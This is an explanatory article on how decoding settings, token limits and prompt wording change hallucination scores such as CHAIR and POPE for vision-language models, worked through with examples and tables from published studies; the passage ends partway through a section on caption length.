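# How decoding settings and prompt wording affect hallucination scores of vision-language models

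## What is measured, and what can be set?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption images and answer questions about them. Sometimes the text visibly contradicts the image, for example by mentioning a bench that isn't there. Researchers call this hallucination. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort it into invented objects, wrong attributes (a blue car described as red) and wrong relations (a man described as standing beside a horse he is riding). Most benchmark designers concentrate on invented objects because they can check for them using a list of what is in the image.

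A hallucination benchmark gives a model a score, usually a percentage, which researchers use to rank models and to show that a new method helps. The score depends on the model, but also on how researchers choose, for each run, to pick words from the model's probabilities, limit the answer's length and phrase the request. If two runs differ in these choices as well as in the method under test, a gap between their scores could come from either. Much of the evidence on this concerns LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a standard test case.

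### From an image to a sentence

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, describe the usual design. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small network projects these into the space that the language model uses for words, and the resulting image tokens go in front of the tokens of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). From there the language model works as it does on plain text. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

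p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

The network gives each possible next token a probability. A separate rule then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called decoding, and there are several such rules. Suppose the caption so far reads "A woman sits on a", and the network gives "bench" a probability of 0.6, "chair" 0.3 and "horse" 0.1.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, here "bench", so the same image and prompt give the same caption every time, or very nearly. Lee (2026) notes in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* that in half-precision arithmetic, a different batch size can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. In that study, however, changing the batch size for the base model changed none of the gains by more than 0.15 points.

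Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so one caption in ten would put the woman on a horse. Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

p_T(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 "bench" rises to 0.78 and "horse" falls to 0.02. At T = 2 they are 0.47 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature has no effect under greedy decoding itself, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) points out, because it never changes which token is most probable.

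Two further rules remove improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The values chosen matter more than the rule's name. The nucleus-sampling runs in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) use a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.7. In the bench example, that temperature raises the probability of "bench" to 0.78. This exceeds 0.7, so only "bench" is kept and sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding at this step.

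Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total probability. It can find a more probable text than greedy decoding does. For example, if "bench" has probability 0.6 and "chair" has 0.3, greedy decoding picks "bench". But if the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "bench" and 0.9 after "chair", the text with "chair" has the higher total probability, 0.27 compared with 0.24. The number of texts kept is the beam width, which is 2 in the activation-steering paper and 5 in *SAKED* (2026).

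It is not obvious in advance which decoding rule should produce the fewest hallucinations. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures among the causes of hallucination, on the grounds that an early wrong token affects every later prediction. But sampling can cause the same problem, because it will eventually pick a wrong word, such as "horse" for an image without one, and the rest of the caption then has to fit that word.

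An answer ends when the decoding rule picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which is a candidate at every step, or when the text reaches the token limit, the largest number of tokens that a model may write in one answer (often max_new_tokens in code). The limit can cut the text off mid-sentence. Greedy decoding picks the EOS token at the first step where its score is higher than every other token's. Lee uses this by adding a constant to the EOS score, which makes the model stop earlier. The text before the stopping point doesn't change, so the shorter caption is exactly the opening of the longer one.

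### CHAIR

The oldest of the benchmarks, and still the usual one for captions, is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built it on MSCOCO, or COCO for short, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 categories of object. It gives two numbers:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

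CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

To count hallucinated objects, a script splits the caption into words, makes them singular and looks each one up in a fixed list of synonyms, which maps "player" to person and "puppy" to dog. It then checks whether each category appears in the image's COCO labels or in captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone overstated hallucination. COCO labels only dining tables, while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, and people leave out many of the objects in a picture.

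CHAIR needs to be read alongside object recall, because a model that named no objects would never be wrong. Object recall, or coverage, is the share of objects in the image that the answer names. On COCO, the usual computation, described in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), adds up the true categories that the captions name over all images and divides by the total number of true categories. Many papers omit recall. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) criticizes this because a short answer may contain few hallucinations but also be of little help.

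### One caption, scored by hand

Take an invented photograph of a man playing with his dog. Labels and reference captions together give five categories: person, dog, frisbee, backpack and car. Nobody but the man is in the picture. A model writes:

> A man throws a frisbee to his dog. The dog jumps for the frisbee while a woman watches from a bench under a tree, a backpack at her feet.

The script finds eight mentions.

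| Word | Category | Category in the image? |
|---|---|---|
| man | person | yes |
| frisbee | frisbee | yes |
| dog | dog | yes |
| dog | dog | yes |
| frisbee | frisbee | yes |
| woman | person | yes |
| bench | bench | no |
| backpack | backpack | yes |

One of the caption's eight mentions is a hallucination, so CHAIR_I is 12.5%. CHAIR_S is 100% because this is the only caption scored and it contains a hallucination. The caption names four of the five true categories, missing only the car, so recall is 80%. If a token limit had cut the caption after "his dog", both CHAIR scores would be zero and recall would be 60%.

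The woman is invented, like the bench, but she does not count as a hallucination because the man already makes "person" one of the true categories. The tree does not count either, whether or not it is real, because trees are not among the 80 categories.

Repeats distort the score in a less obvious way. Rohrbach and colleagues' code counts every mention, including the second "dog" and the second "frisbee". One more sentence about the dog and the frisbee would lower CHAIR_I to 1 in 10, and one about the woman on her bench would raise it to 2 in 10, though neither would add a new object. If each category is counted once, one of the caption's five objects is hallucinated, or 20%. The gap is just as wide in real captions. Lee found that 57 to 65% of object mentions on COCO repeat a category already named in the same caption. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 14.4% per mention and 26.4% per distinct object.

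String matching introduces its own errors. If the model had written "an orange frisbee", the script would have recorded a hallucinated fruit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, dropped "orange" from their main results for this reason. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, checked the script's verdicts more systematically and found three kinds of miscount: the colour orange, verb forms such as "seated" and "tied" that the script counts as a seat and a necktie, and negations such as "no dog". These miscounts made up 9 of the 431 hallucinations recorded for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 127 of the 440 recorded for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and much wordier model.

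Wang and Lai ran four models on the same 500 COCO images, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. They also counted each real or hallucinated object once per image, and the two "distinct" columns below are based on those counts. All columns except length are percentages.

| Model | Mean length (tokens) | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated among distinct objects | Distinct, without miscounts | Recall |
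|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 34.4 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 57.8 | 9.5 | 26.6 | 20.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 79.5 |

Whether Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinates less than LLaVA-1.5-7B depends on the metric. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinates about a third less by CHAIR_I but more by CHAIR_S, and per distinct object the two score the same until miscounts are removed. Caption length probably explains much of the disagreement. Geigle and colleagues dropped CHAIR_S from their study because a long caption is more likely to contain at least one error, even if the rest is accurate. CHAIR_I can instead favor long captions, because repeated mentions of real objects increase its denominator.

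Geigle and colleagues also object that many vision-language models have been trained on COCO images and annotations, so CHAIR probably understates how much these models hallucinate on other images. Repairing the script would not solve this problem.

### The other benchmarks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, tried to get round the training-data problem by collecting 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free repositories and annotating them afresh. The prompt is "Describe this image." A script extracts the nouns from each answer, keeps those on AMBER's own object list and computes four quantities for the answer R:

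CHAIR(R) = 1 − (mentioned objects that are in the annotation / all mentioned objects)

Cover(R) = mentioned objects that are in the annotation / all objects in the annotation

Hal(R) = 1 if CHAIR(R) is not zero, and 0 otherwise

Cog(R) = mentioned objects that the annotators listed as absent but easy to imagine in the image / all mentioned objects

AMBER averages each score over all answers. Its Hal therefore corresponds to CHAIR_S and its Cover to recall, but its CHAIR differs from COCO's CHAIR_I. CHAIR_I pools all mentions before dividing, whereas AMBER's CHAIR gives every answer the same weight. If one answer has 1 wrong object out of 2 and another has 1 out of 18, pooling gives 10% and averaging gives 28%. In the original paper, LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8 on CHAIR, 51.0 on Cover and 36.4 on Hal.

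POPE uses questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" instead of captions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because they found CHAIR too unstable. Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which come in three sets: random objects, popular objects that are frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial objects that often appear together with those in the image. Accuracy is the share of correct answers.

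Half of POPE's questions have the correct answer yes, so a model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy. POPE therefore also reports the yes ratio, the share of questions that a model answers with yes. On the random set, mPLUG-Owl, one of the early models, reached 53.3% accuracy with a yes ratio of 96%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers, was 68.1, only slightly above the 66.7 that a model would get by answering yes to every question.

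Two more benchmarks use a language model to assess answers. Object HalBench evaluates COCO captions much as CHAIR does, but uses a GPT model to help find the hallucinated objects. The alignment study that asked for recall examined both and described them as significantly noisy. In MMHal-Bench, a language model rates open-ended answers for quality and hallucination. The benchmark has only 96 image–question pairs, according to *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025), so a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

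### Two families of remedies

Preference training fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable. The four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee compares differ in where these pairs came from. RLAIF-V used feedback from open-source AI models, CHAIR-DPO used a reward based on CHAIR, CSR used the model's scoring of its own answers, and HA-DPO used captions with hallucinations inserted on purpose.

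Training-free methods change how the model generates text without changing its weights. Contrastive decoding, the best-known family, subtracts the model's token scores under a degraded input from its token scores under the real one. Other methods adjust the model's attention or internal states during generation. Still others, such as Wang and Lai's CLOSE, check each object as the model mentions it and delete the doubtful ones.

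For both families the evidence is typically a table with the base model in one row, the treated model in another and a lower CHAIR score in the second. (The base model is the model before preference training or any decoding method.)

### When a setting becomes a hidden variable

A setting is a hidden variable in a comparison of hallucination scores if it changes the score, differs between the runs or papers being compared, and is either unreported or reported but ignored in the comparison. If any of these conditions is not met, the setting does not distort the comparison.

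Rohrbach and colleagues showed in 2018 that decoding affects the hallucination score. They ran their captioning systems with a beam width of 5 and then tried narrower beams. For systems with ordinary training, the widest beam gave the least hallucination. For Att2In, a captioning system that they had also trained by reinforcement learning, the widest beam gave more hallucination than greedy decoding, with a CHAIR_S of 12.2 at width 5 and 10.8 at width 1 (greedy). Because the direction of the effect depends on the training, adding the same constant to every system's score cannot correct for beam width.

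The token limit also differs between papers. *SAKED* sets it to 512 for CHAIR but 64 for AMBER, while Lee allows 512 on both, as do Wang and Lai. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes 97 tokens on average on AMBER when it has room, so a limit of 64 must cut many of its answers short, while a limit of 512 must cut hardly any. *SAKED* applies the same limit to every method, so the comparison within the paper is sound in this respect, but its AMBER figures are not directly comparable with those from papers that use a different limit.

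The wording of the prompt also varies. For CHAIR, it is "Please describe this image in detail." in *Focus Matters* (2026), "Please help me describe the image in detail." in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) and "Describe this image in detail." in *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026). Li and colleagues found that switching between two prompts of similar meaning could double the CHAIR scores of some 2023 models, though differences as small as these may not affect scores.

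Papers sometimes leave decoding settings unstated. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) lists temperatures and token limits for each model and says that all other sampling parameters stay at the defaults of the software or the provider. This doesn't undermine its comparisons, because the runs within each one share their configuration, but anyone comparing a new result with them has to know what those defaults were.

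By contrast, the differences in decoding settings in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* are harmless. Of its 104 runs on multiple-choice questions, 96 allow answers of up to 48 tokens and apply a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The other 8 allow up to 32 tokens and apply no penalty. The paper reports all this and adds that about 0.08% of answers reached their limit. The unequal limits can therefore hardly have affected the result.

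When the settings match, separate papers agree fairly well. Lee and Wang and Lai both ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and 512 tokens, on different random sets of 500 COCO images, and got a CHAIR_I of 14.4 and 14.0. The choice of images therefore doesn't explain gaps of many points between published figures for the same model.

The method under test can also contain a hidden variable. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the gains of contrastive decoding on free-form text to an accompanying rule that restricts sampling, making it closer to greedy decoding.

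## How much does sampling raise the score compared with greedy decoding?

Sampling usually produces more hallucinations than greedy decoding. In most published tests, it raises the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR_S) by 2 to 8 percentage points, although a few tests show no difference or a decrease. Unlike greedy decoding, sampling regularly picks tokens that the model doesn't rank first, and these tokens then influence the rest of the text.

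### The arithmetic of a single answer

Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on the right answer to a yes/no question. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94.1%, so the error rate falls to 5.9%. Under greedy decoding, the error rate is zero.

If the model puts only 20% on the right answer, however, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 is right one time in five. Which rule wins over a whole benchmark depends on how often the model's top answer is right. Take a well-calibrated model, meaning one that is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. Greedy decoding scores 80% on those questions. Sampling picks the top answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. For a confidence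 of c, the lead of greedy decoding is

c − [c² + (1 − c)²] = (2c − 1)(1 − c)

Greedy decoding's lead over sampling is zero at 50% confidence, where both answers are equally good, and at 100%, where sampling never picks the second answer. The lead peaks at 12.5 points when the model is 75% confident and falls to one point at 99%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, prove a more general result. Let q be the model's probability for an answer and p the probability that the answer is right. A rule's accuracy is the average p of the answers it picks, and its calibration error is the average gap between q and p on those answers. Greedy decoding's accuracy cannot be lower than its average q minus its calibration error. Sampling's accuracy cannot be higher than its average q plus its calibration error. Greedy decoding therefore wins or ties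 whenever

(average q under greedy) − (average q under sampling) ≥ (calibration error under greedy) + (calibration error under sampling)

Greedy decoding does better than sampling when the model is clearly more confident in its top answers than in the ones it samples and its confidence is roughly accurate. It can also do better when these conditions don't hold.

The condition held when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. They took the model's five best candidate answers to each question and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The top candidate had an average confidence of 87.6% and was right 86.2% of the time. For the second candidate, the figures were 7.8% and 7.4%. Because the model's confidence was this accurate, drawing the second answer was nearly always a mistake. They also estimated the condition from 200 training questions before looking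 at any test results, and used it to correctly predict that greedy decoding would beat top-k sampling.

The model makes such a choice at every token of a caption. Suppose very unlikely tokens together hold 1% of the probability at each step. A sampled caption of 100 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. Many of these tokens are harmless, such as "large" in place of the more likely "big". Others name an object that isn't in the image, and the next sentence may go on to describe that object's location.

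### The first measurements

Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of sampling on mPLUG-Owl in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They had it describe COCO images and used a second model, HaELM, to decide whether each description contained a hallucination. They built HaELM by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-7B on 20,000 descriptions, half with deliberate errors, that ChatGPT had written from COCO's reference captions. HaELM answers yes or no based on the reference captions and the description, without access to the image.

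The share of descriptions that HaELM flagged rose with temperature:

| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (%) | 24.7 | 26.6 | 31.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

It also rose with the number of tokens that top-k sampling could choose from, where k = 1 is greedy decoding:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (%) | 24.7 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 42.4 |

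The figure of 35.9 appears at both temperature 1 and k = 3, so these were probably the default settings. If so, the temperature runs sampled from only three tokens at each step, and neither table covers unrestricted sampling.

A larger problem is that the judge, HaELM, was right about only 61% of the real descriptions that people had checked, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5. On mPLUG-Owl's descriptions, it flagged 43% of those with a hallucination, but also more than a third of those without one. A judge with these error rates would flag between about a third and 43% of descriptions whatever the true hallucination rate was. The percentages in the two tables are therefore poor estimates of how often mPLUG-Owl hallucinated. The upward trend is suggestive, but it needed confirmation with a better measure.

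### Captions from newer models

Later studies confirm this with CHAIR. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 on 500 COCO images, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | CHAIR_S, sampling | CHAIR_S, greedy | CHAIR_I, sampling | CHAIR_I, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 50.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |
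| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 22.8 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 29.4 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The two newer models hallucinate less with both greedy decoding and sampling, but they are no less sensitive to which one is used. Sampling raises CHAIR_S by more than a third for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by about 15% for the other two models.

These figures come without recall or caption length, so greedy decoding might score better only because its captions name fewer objects. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) rules this out for LLaVA-1.5. The paper introduces MESA, which trains a small extra network to determine how to shift the model's internal states during generation. It also tests the base model under six decoding rules on 1,000 COCO images, with a 512-token limit.

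| Decoding rule | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 50.8 | 15.0 | 77.6 | 99.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 76.2 | 98.5 |
| Top-k 50 | 52.8 | 16.0 | 74.5 | 102.9 |
| Top-p 0.7, temperature 0.5 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 78.3 | 98.2 |
| Top-k 50, temperature 0.5 | 51.2 | 14.9 | 76.7 | 98.2 |

Greedy decoding has the lowest CHAIR scores, though its captions are as long as most of the others and only one decoding rule has higher recall. Top-k sampling at full temperature does worst on all three quality measures, inventing more objects and missing more real ones. The gaps are smaller than in the previous table, and with 1,000 images the smallest could be due to chance.

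Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, found less consistent results on four models, using unrestricted sampling and a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model | CHAIR_S, sampling | CHAIR_S, greedy | CHAIR_I, sampling | CHAIR_I, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 51.0 | 54.6 | 24.2 | 13.6 |
| Shikra | 48.9 | 47.1 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
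| LLaVA-NeXT | 42.6 | 42.9 | 14.1 | 13.2 |

Sampling gives a worse CHAIR_I score than greedy decoding for every model. Its CHAIR_S score is slightly worse for two models, about equal for LLaVA-NeXT and better for InstructBLIP. The two metrics can differ because CHAIR_S counts a caption once, however many invented objects it contains. About half of these captions contain a hallucination even under greedy decoding, and a second invented object in one of them raises CHAIR_I but not CHAIR_S. This could explain a small gap in CHAIR_S but not InstructBLIP's lower CHAIR_S under sampling, which a change in caption length could explain.

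For LLaVA-1.5-7B, one paper reports a CHAIR_S of 49.6 with greedy decoding and 51.3 with unrestricted sampling, and another reports 50.0 and 57.4. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports a greedy score of 47.9. The greedy scores differ by about two points and the sampled scores by about six. If a researcher copies a sampling baseline from an earlier paper, the choice of paper can therefore change a method's apparent improvement by several points.

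Sampling also makes captions worse in other respects. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CapArena, where GPT-4o compares a model's captions with those of three reference models. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. Greedy decoding scored 11.8. At temperature 1, plain sampling scored −7.2, and the best of the six sampling rules scored 5.8, even though its captions were slightly longer.

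### Yes/no questions

Huo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's yes/no questions with both sampling and greedy decoding. On COCO images with randomly chosen absent objects, accuracy was 84.9% with sampling and 88.8% with greedy decoding. With adversarial objects, which often appear alongside those in the image, it was 78.7% and 79.3% respectively. The smaller gap fits the arithmetic above, because adversarial questions are the most likely to lead a model to give the wrong answer a higher probability, and greedy decoding always gets a question wrong when that happens.

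The gap can be much larger for a weak model. Chen, Liu and colleagues quote POPE results from *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025), averaged over the random, popular and adversarial questions:

| Model | Accuracy, nucleus sampling | Accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 60.6 | 76.8 |
| Shikra | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8 | 84.4 |

Another comparison on LLaVA-1.5 appears in Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, a paper on a training-free method of that name. It covers POPE and MME, a broader benchmark of yes/no questions that gives a total in points. These are the scores for the base model:

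| Decoding rule | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.7 | 77.61 | 78.43 | 1792 |
| Top-k 50 | 76.62 | 77.32 | 1774 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 79.13 | 78.56 | 1803 |
| Greedy, according to the paper | 79.83 | 79.29 | 1810 |

The last row, which gives greedy decoding a narrow lead, probably reports sampling instead. Both of its POPE figures equal, to two decimals, the averages of the LLaVA-1.5 results in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). That paper introduced the contrastive method VCD and obtained those results by sampling from the full distribution. Actual greedy decoding gave LLaVA-1.5 an average POPE accuracy of 83.6% in Huo and colleagues' tests and 84.8% in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*.

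If the last row does come from unrestricted sampling, the other rows look odd too, because top-p sampling at 0.7 scores below it. Top-p sampling at 0.7 drops the second answer whenever the model gives the first a probability of at least 70%, so it should score close to greedy decoding on a yes/no question. The table therefore can't show how the four rules rank. It also overstates residual decoding's lead over greedy decoding. Residual decoding reached 87.23%, which is 7.4 points above the row in the table but only 2 to 4 points above the genuine greedy results.

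Huo and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on MME, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1,511 points under greedy decoding and 1,472 under sampling. They use a version of the MME total that is not comparable with the one in the table.

### When the gap is large and when it is small

In their 2026 study of visual questions, Chen, Liu and colleagues tested six sampling rules on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. The hallucination rate was 34% under greedy decoding and between 35% and 43% under sampling, so even the best sampling rule produced about one more hallucinated answer than greedy decoding. The comparison favors sampling, because they reported the best settings they found for each rule, and greedy decoding has nothing to tune.

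Accuracy falls further at higher temperatures. On ChartQA, the same model answered 83.1% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. With plain sampling, accuracy was 79.6% at temperature 0.7, 76.1% at temperature 1 and 48.3% at temperature 2. Not all wrong answers about a chart are hallucinations in the sense of invented objects, but when Chen, Liu and colleagues examined 177 questions that the model got right under greedy decoding and wrong under top-k sampling, only 2.5% of the wrong answers meant roughly the same as the right one. Some were far off, such as 26,000 instead of 2.6.

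Greedy decoding can lose its advantage over sampling when a model's confidence poorly predicts whether its answers are correct. On ChartQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B was less well calibrated than the Qwen models, and it gained less from greedy decoding. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.8% with greedy decoding and 35.7% with top-p sampling at temperature 1. That difference is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Sampling beat greedy decoding in only this one of 27 combinations of three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures.

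Sampling has more chances to introduce an error in a longer response because each token is a separate random draw. A one-word answer takes a single draw, while a caption takes a hundred or more.

Truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling, can eliminate most of the increase in score. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* includes runs that sample at temperature 1 but exclude every token less than a tenth as probable as the top token. This is the plausibility constraint normally used with contrastive decoding, applied here without the contrastive term. It lowered CHAIR_S from 31.2 to 23.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 33.5 to 29.7 for InternVL3-8B, both within a point of greedy decoding. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it lowered the score from 57.4 to 53.4, about halfway to the greedy score. LLaVA-1.5-7B probably assigns higher probabilities to wrong second and third choices,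 so truncation doesn't remove them.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, most of the extra hallucinations came from tokens to which the model assigned very low probabilities. Knowing that a paper used sampling is therefore of little use without the temperature and the cut-off. In the yes/no example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, top-p sampling at 0.7 is identical to greedy decoding, while the plausibility constraint keeps both answers and so has no effect.

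### Beam search

Like greedy decoding, beam search avoids random draws, but it also looks ahead. In recent tests, looking ahead generally doesn't reduce hallucinations, which suggests that they don't come mainly from greedy decoding's failure to do so. *SAKED* reports an average CHAIR_S over five models of 42.8 for greedy decoding and 44.6 for beam search, with average CHAIR_I at 11.0 and 11.7. On MMHal-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a hallucination rate of 34% with both methods.

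Beam search has few alternatives to explore on yes/no questions because the answers are only a few tokens long. Huo and colleagues use this to explain why OPERA, a method built on beam search, barely changes POPE scores. For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random questions, accuracy was 88.85% with OPERA and 88.81% with greedy decoding.

The proof by Chen, Liu and colleagues can't fully explain why greedy decoding does well on ChartQA. The proof covers picking the most probable complete answer. Greedy decoding does this when the answer is a single token, but it can miss the most probable answer when answers run to several tokens, as they can on ChartQA. Beam search comes closer to picking the most probable answer, yet Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored between 81.0% and 81.4% on ChartQA with beam widths from 3 to 10, compared with 83.1% under greedy decoding.

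Neither rule removes hallucinations to which the model assigns high probability. *Hallucinations in LLMs* warns that low-temperature sampling reinforces associations from training, and the same applies to greedy decoding. If a model has learned to associate chairs with tables, "chair" may be its top choice even when the image has none, and greedy decoding will then write it every time. Half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contain a hallucination even without random sampling.

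### Which rule should a test use?

One reason to test under sampling is that deployed assistants generally use it. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. A greedy score could understate how often users of such a system encounter a hallucination. Sampling also lets researchers repeat a run to see how much the results vary. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that this isn't possible with greedy decoding, the convention in research on detecting hallucinations. They repeated their own detection experiments at temperature 1 and found the same trends.

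Greedy decoding is a better baseline than sampling for judging a new method. It adds no computation, needs no tuning, and is available to anyone who can change the model's decoding settings. If a method beats sampling but not greedy decoding, people who want fewer hallucinations would do better to switch to greedy decoding than to adopt the method.

The VCD paper used sampling for both VCD and the base model, which is a fair comparison but doesn't show whether VCD beats greedy decoding. The MESA paper used greedy decoding for the base model and most of the methods it tested, but sampling for contrastive methods. It reports a CHAIR_S of 56.3 for VCD and 48.8 for the base model. This 7.5-point gap is weak evidence about contrastive decoding, because switching LLaVA-1.5-7B from greedy decoding to plain sampling raised its score by 7.4 points in the three-model comparison.

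The case for greedy decoding as a default is less clear for reasoning models. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested the 4B version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions. The model scored 45.7% with greedy decoding and 47.1% with the best sampling rule. They then used sampling or beam search for the reasoning and greedy decoding for the final answer. This scored higher than using the original rule throughout in 20 of 21 combinations of rule and benchmark, by up to 2.9 points. However, the benchmarks measured accuracy, not hallucination.

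None of these studies compares greedy decoding with sampling on a model released in 2026. Wang and Lai included Qwen3.5-9B in their caption tests, but only with greedy decoding. It is therefore unknown how much sampling adds to the hallucination scores of the newest models. Results from LLaVA-1.5-7B are a particularly poor guide to newer models that reason before they answer.

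## How do the token limit and caption length change the score?

The token limit can change the score far more than sampling does. With greedy decoding, raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens increased the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR_S) from 21% to 46%. Part of the increase occurs because a longer caption has more chances to include one. The rest occurs because the model is less accurate later in the caption.

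### Limit, length and number of objects

The token limit affects a caption only if the model would otherwise have written past it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a limit of 64 tokens cuts off most captions, while a limit of 512 cuts off hardly any.

Caption length affects the CHAIR score only through the objects that the caption names. "A man in a red jacket slowly crosses a wide, empty street" has twelve words and one object on CHAIR's list. "A man, a dog and a bicycle wait beside a parked car" also has twelve words, but four objects. Captions of the same length can therefore differ in how many objects the model could get wrong. Captions can also differ in length under the same token limit. A prompt that asks for detail, or a method that makes the model stop sooner, changes the number of objects even when the limit stays the same.

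### Why more objects mean a higher CHAIR_S

Suppose a model is wrong about each object it names with probability e, independently of the others. A caption with n objects is free of hallucinations with probability (1 − e)^n, so

expected CHAIR_S = 1 − (1 − e)^n

while the expected CHAIR_I is simply e. With an error rate of 5%, captions that name 3 objects give a CHAIR_S of 14%, and captions that name 10 give 40%:

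| Objects named | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S at 5% error per object | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| CHAIR_S at 2.5% error per object | 7% | 12% | 22% | 40% |

CHAIR_I is 5% throughout the first row and 2.5% throughout the second. A model with half the CHAIR_I of another gets the same CHAIR_S, 40%, if it names twice as many objects.

Real errors are not independent. If most hallucinations fall on a few difficult images, CHAIR_S grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because a caption counts only once however many hallucinated objects it contains.

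### The 64/512 convention

Many papers report CHAIR at a limit of 64 tokens, 512 tokens, or both. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) use both limits, following the paper that introduced OPERA, the method built on beam search. They explain that a short answer has less room for mistakes, and that phrases such as "in detail" or "in brief" change how much a model writes. The short limit is meant to test brief responses and the long one full descriptions.

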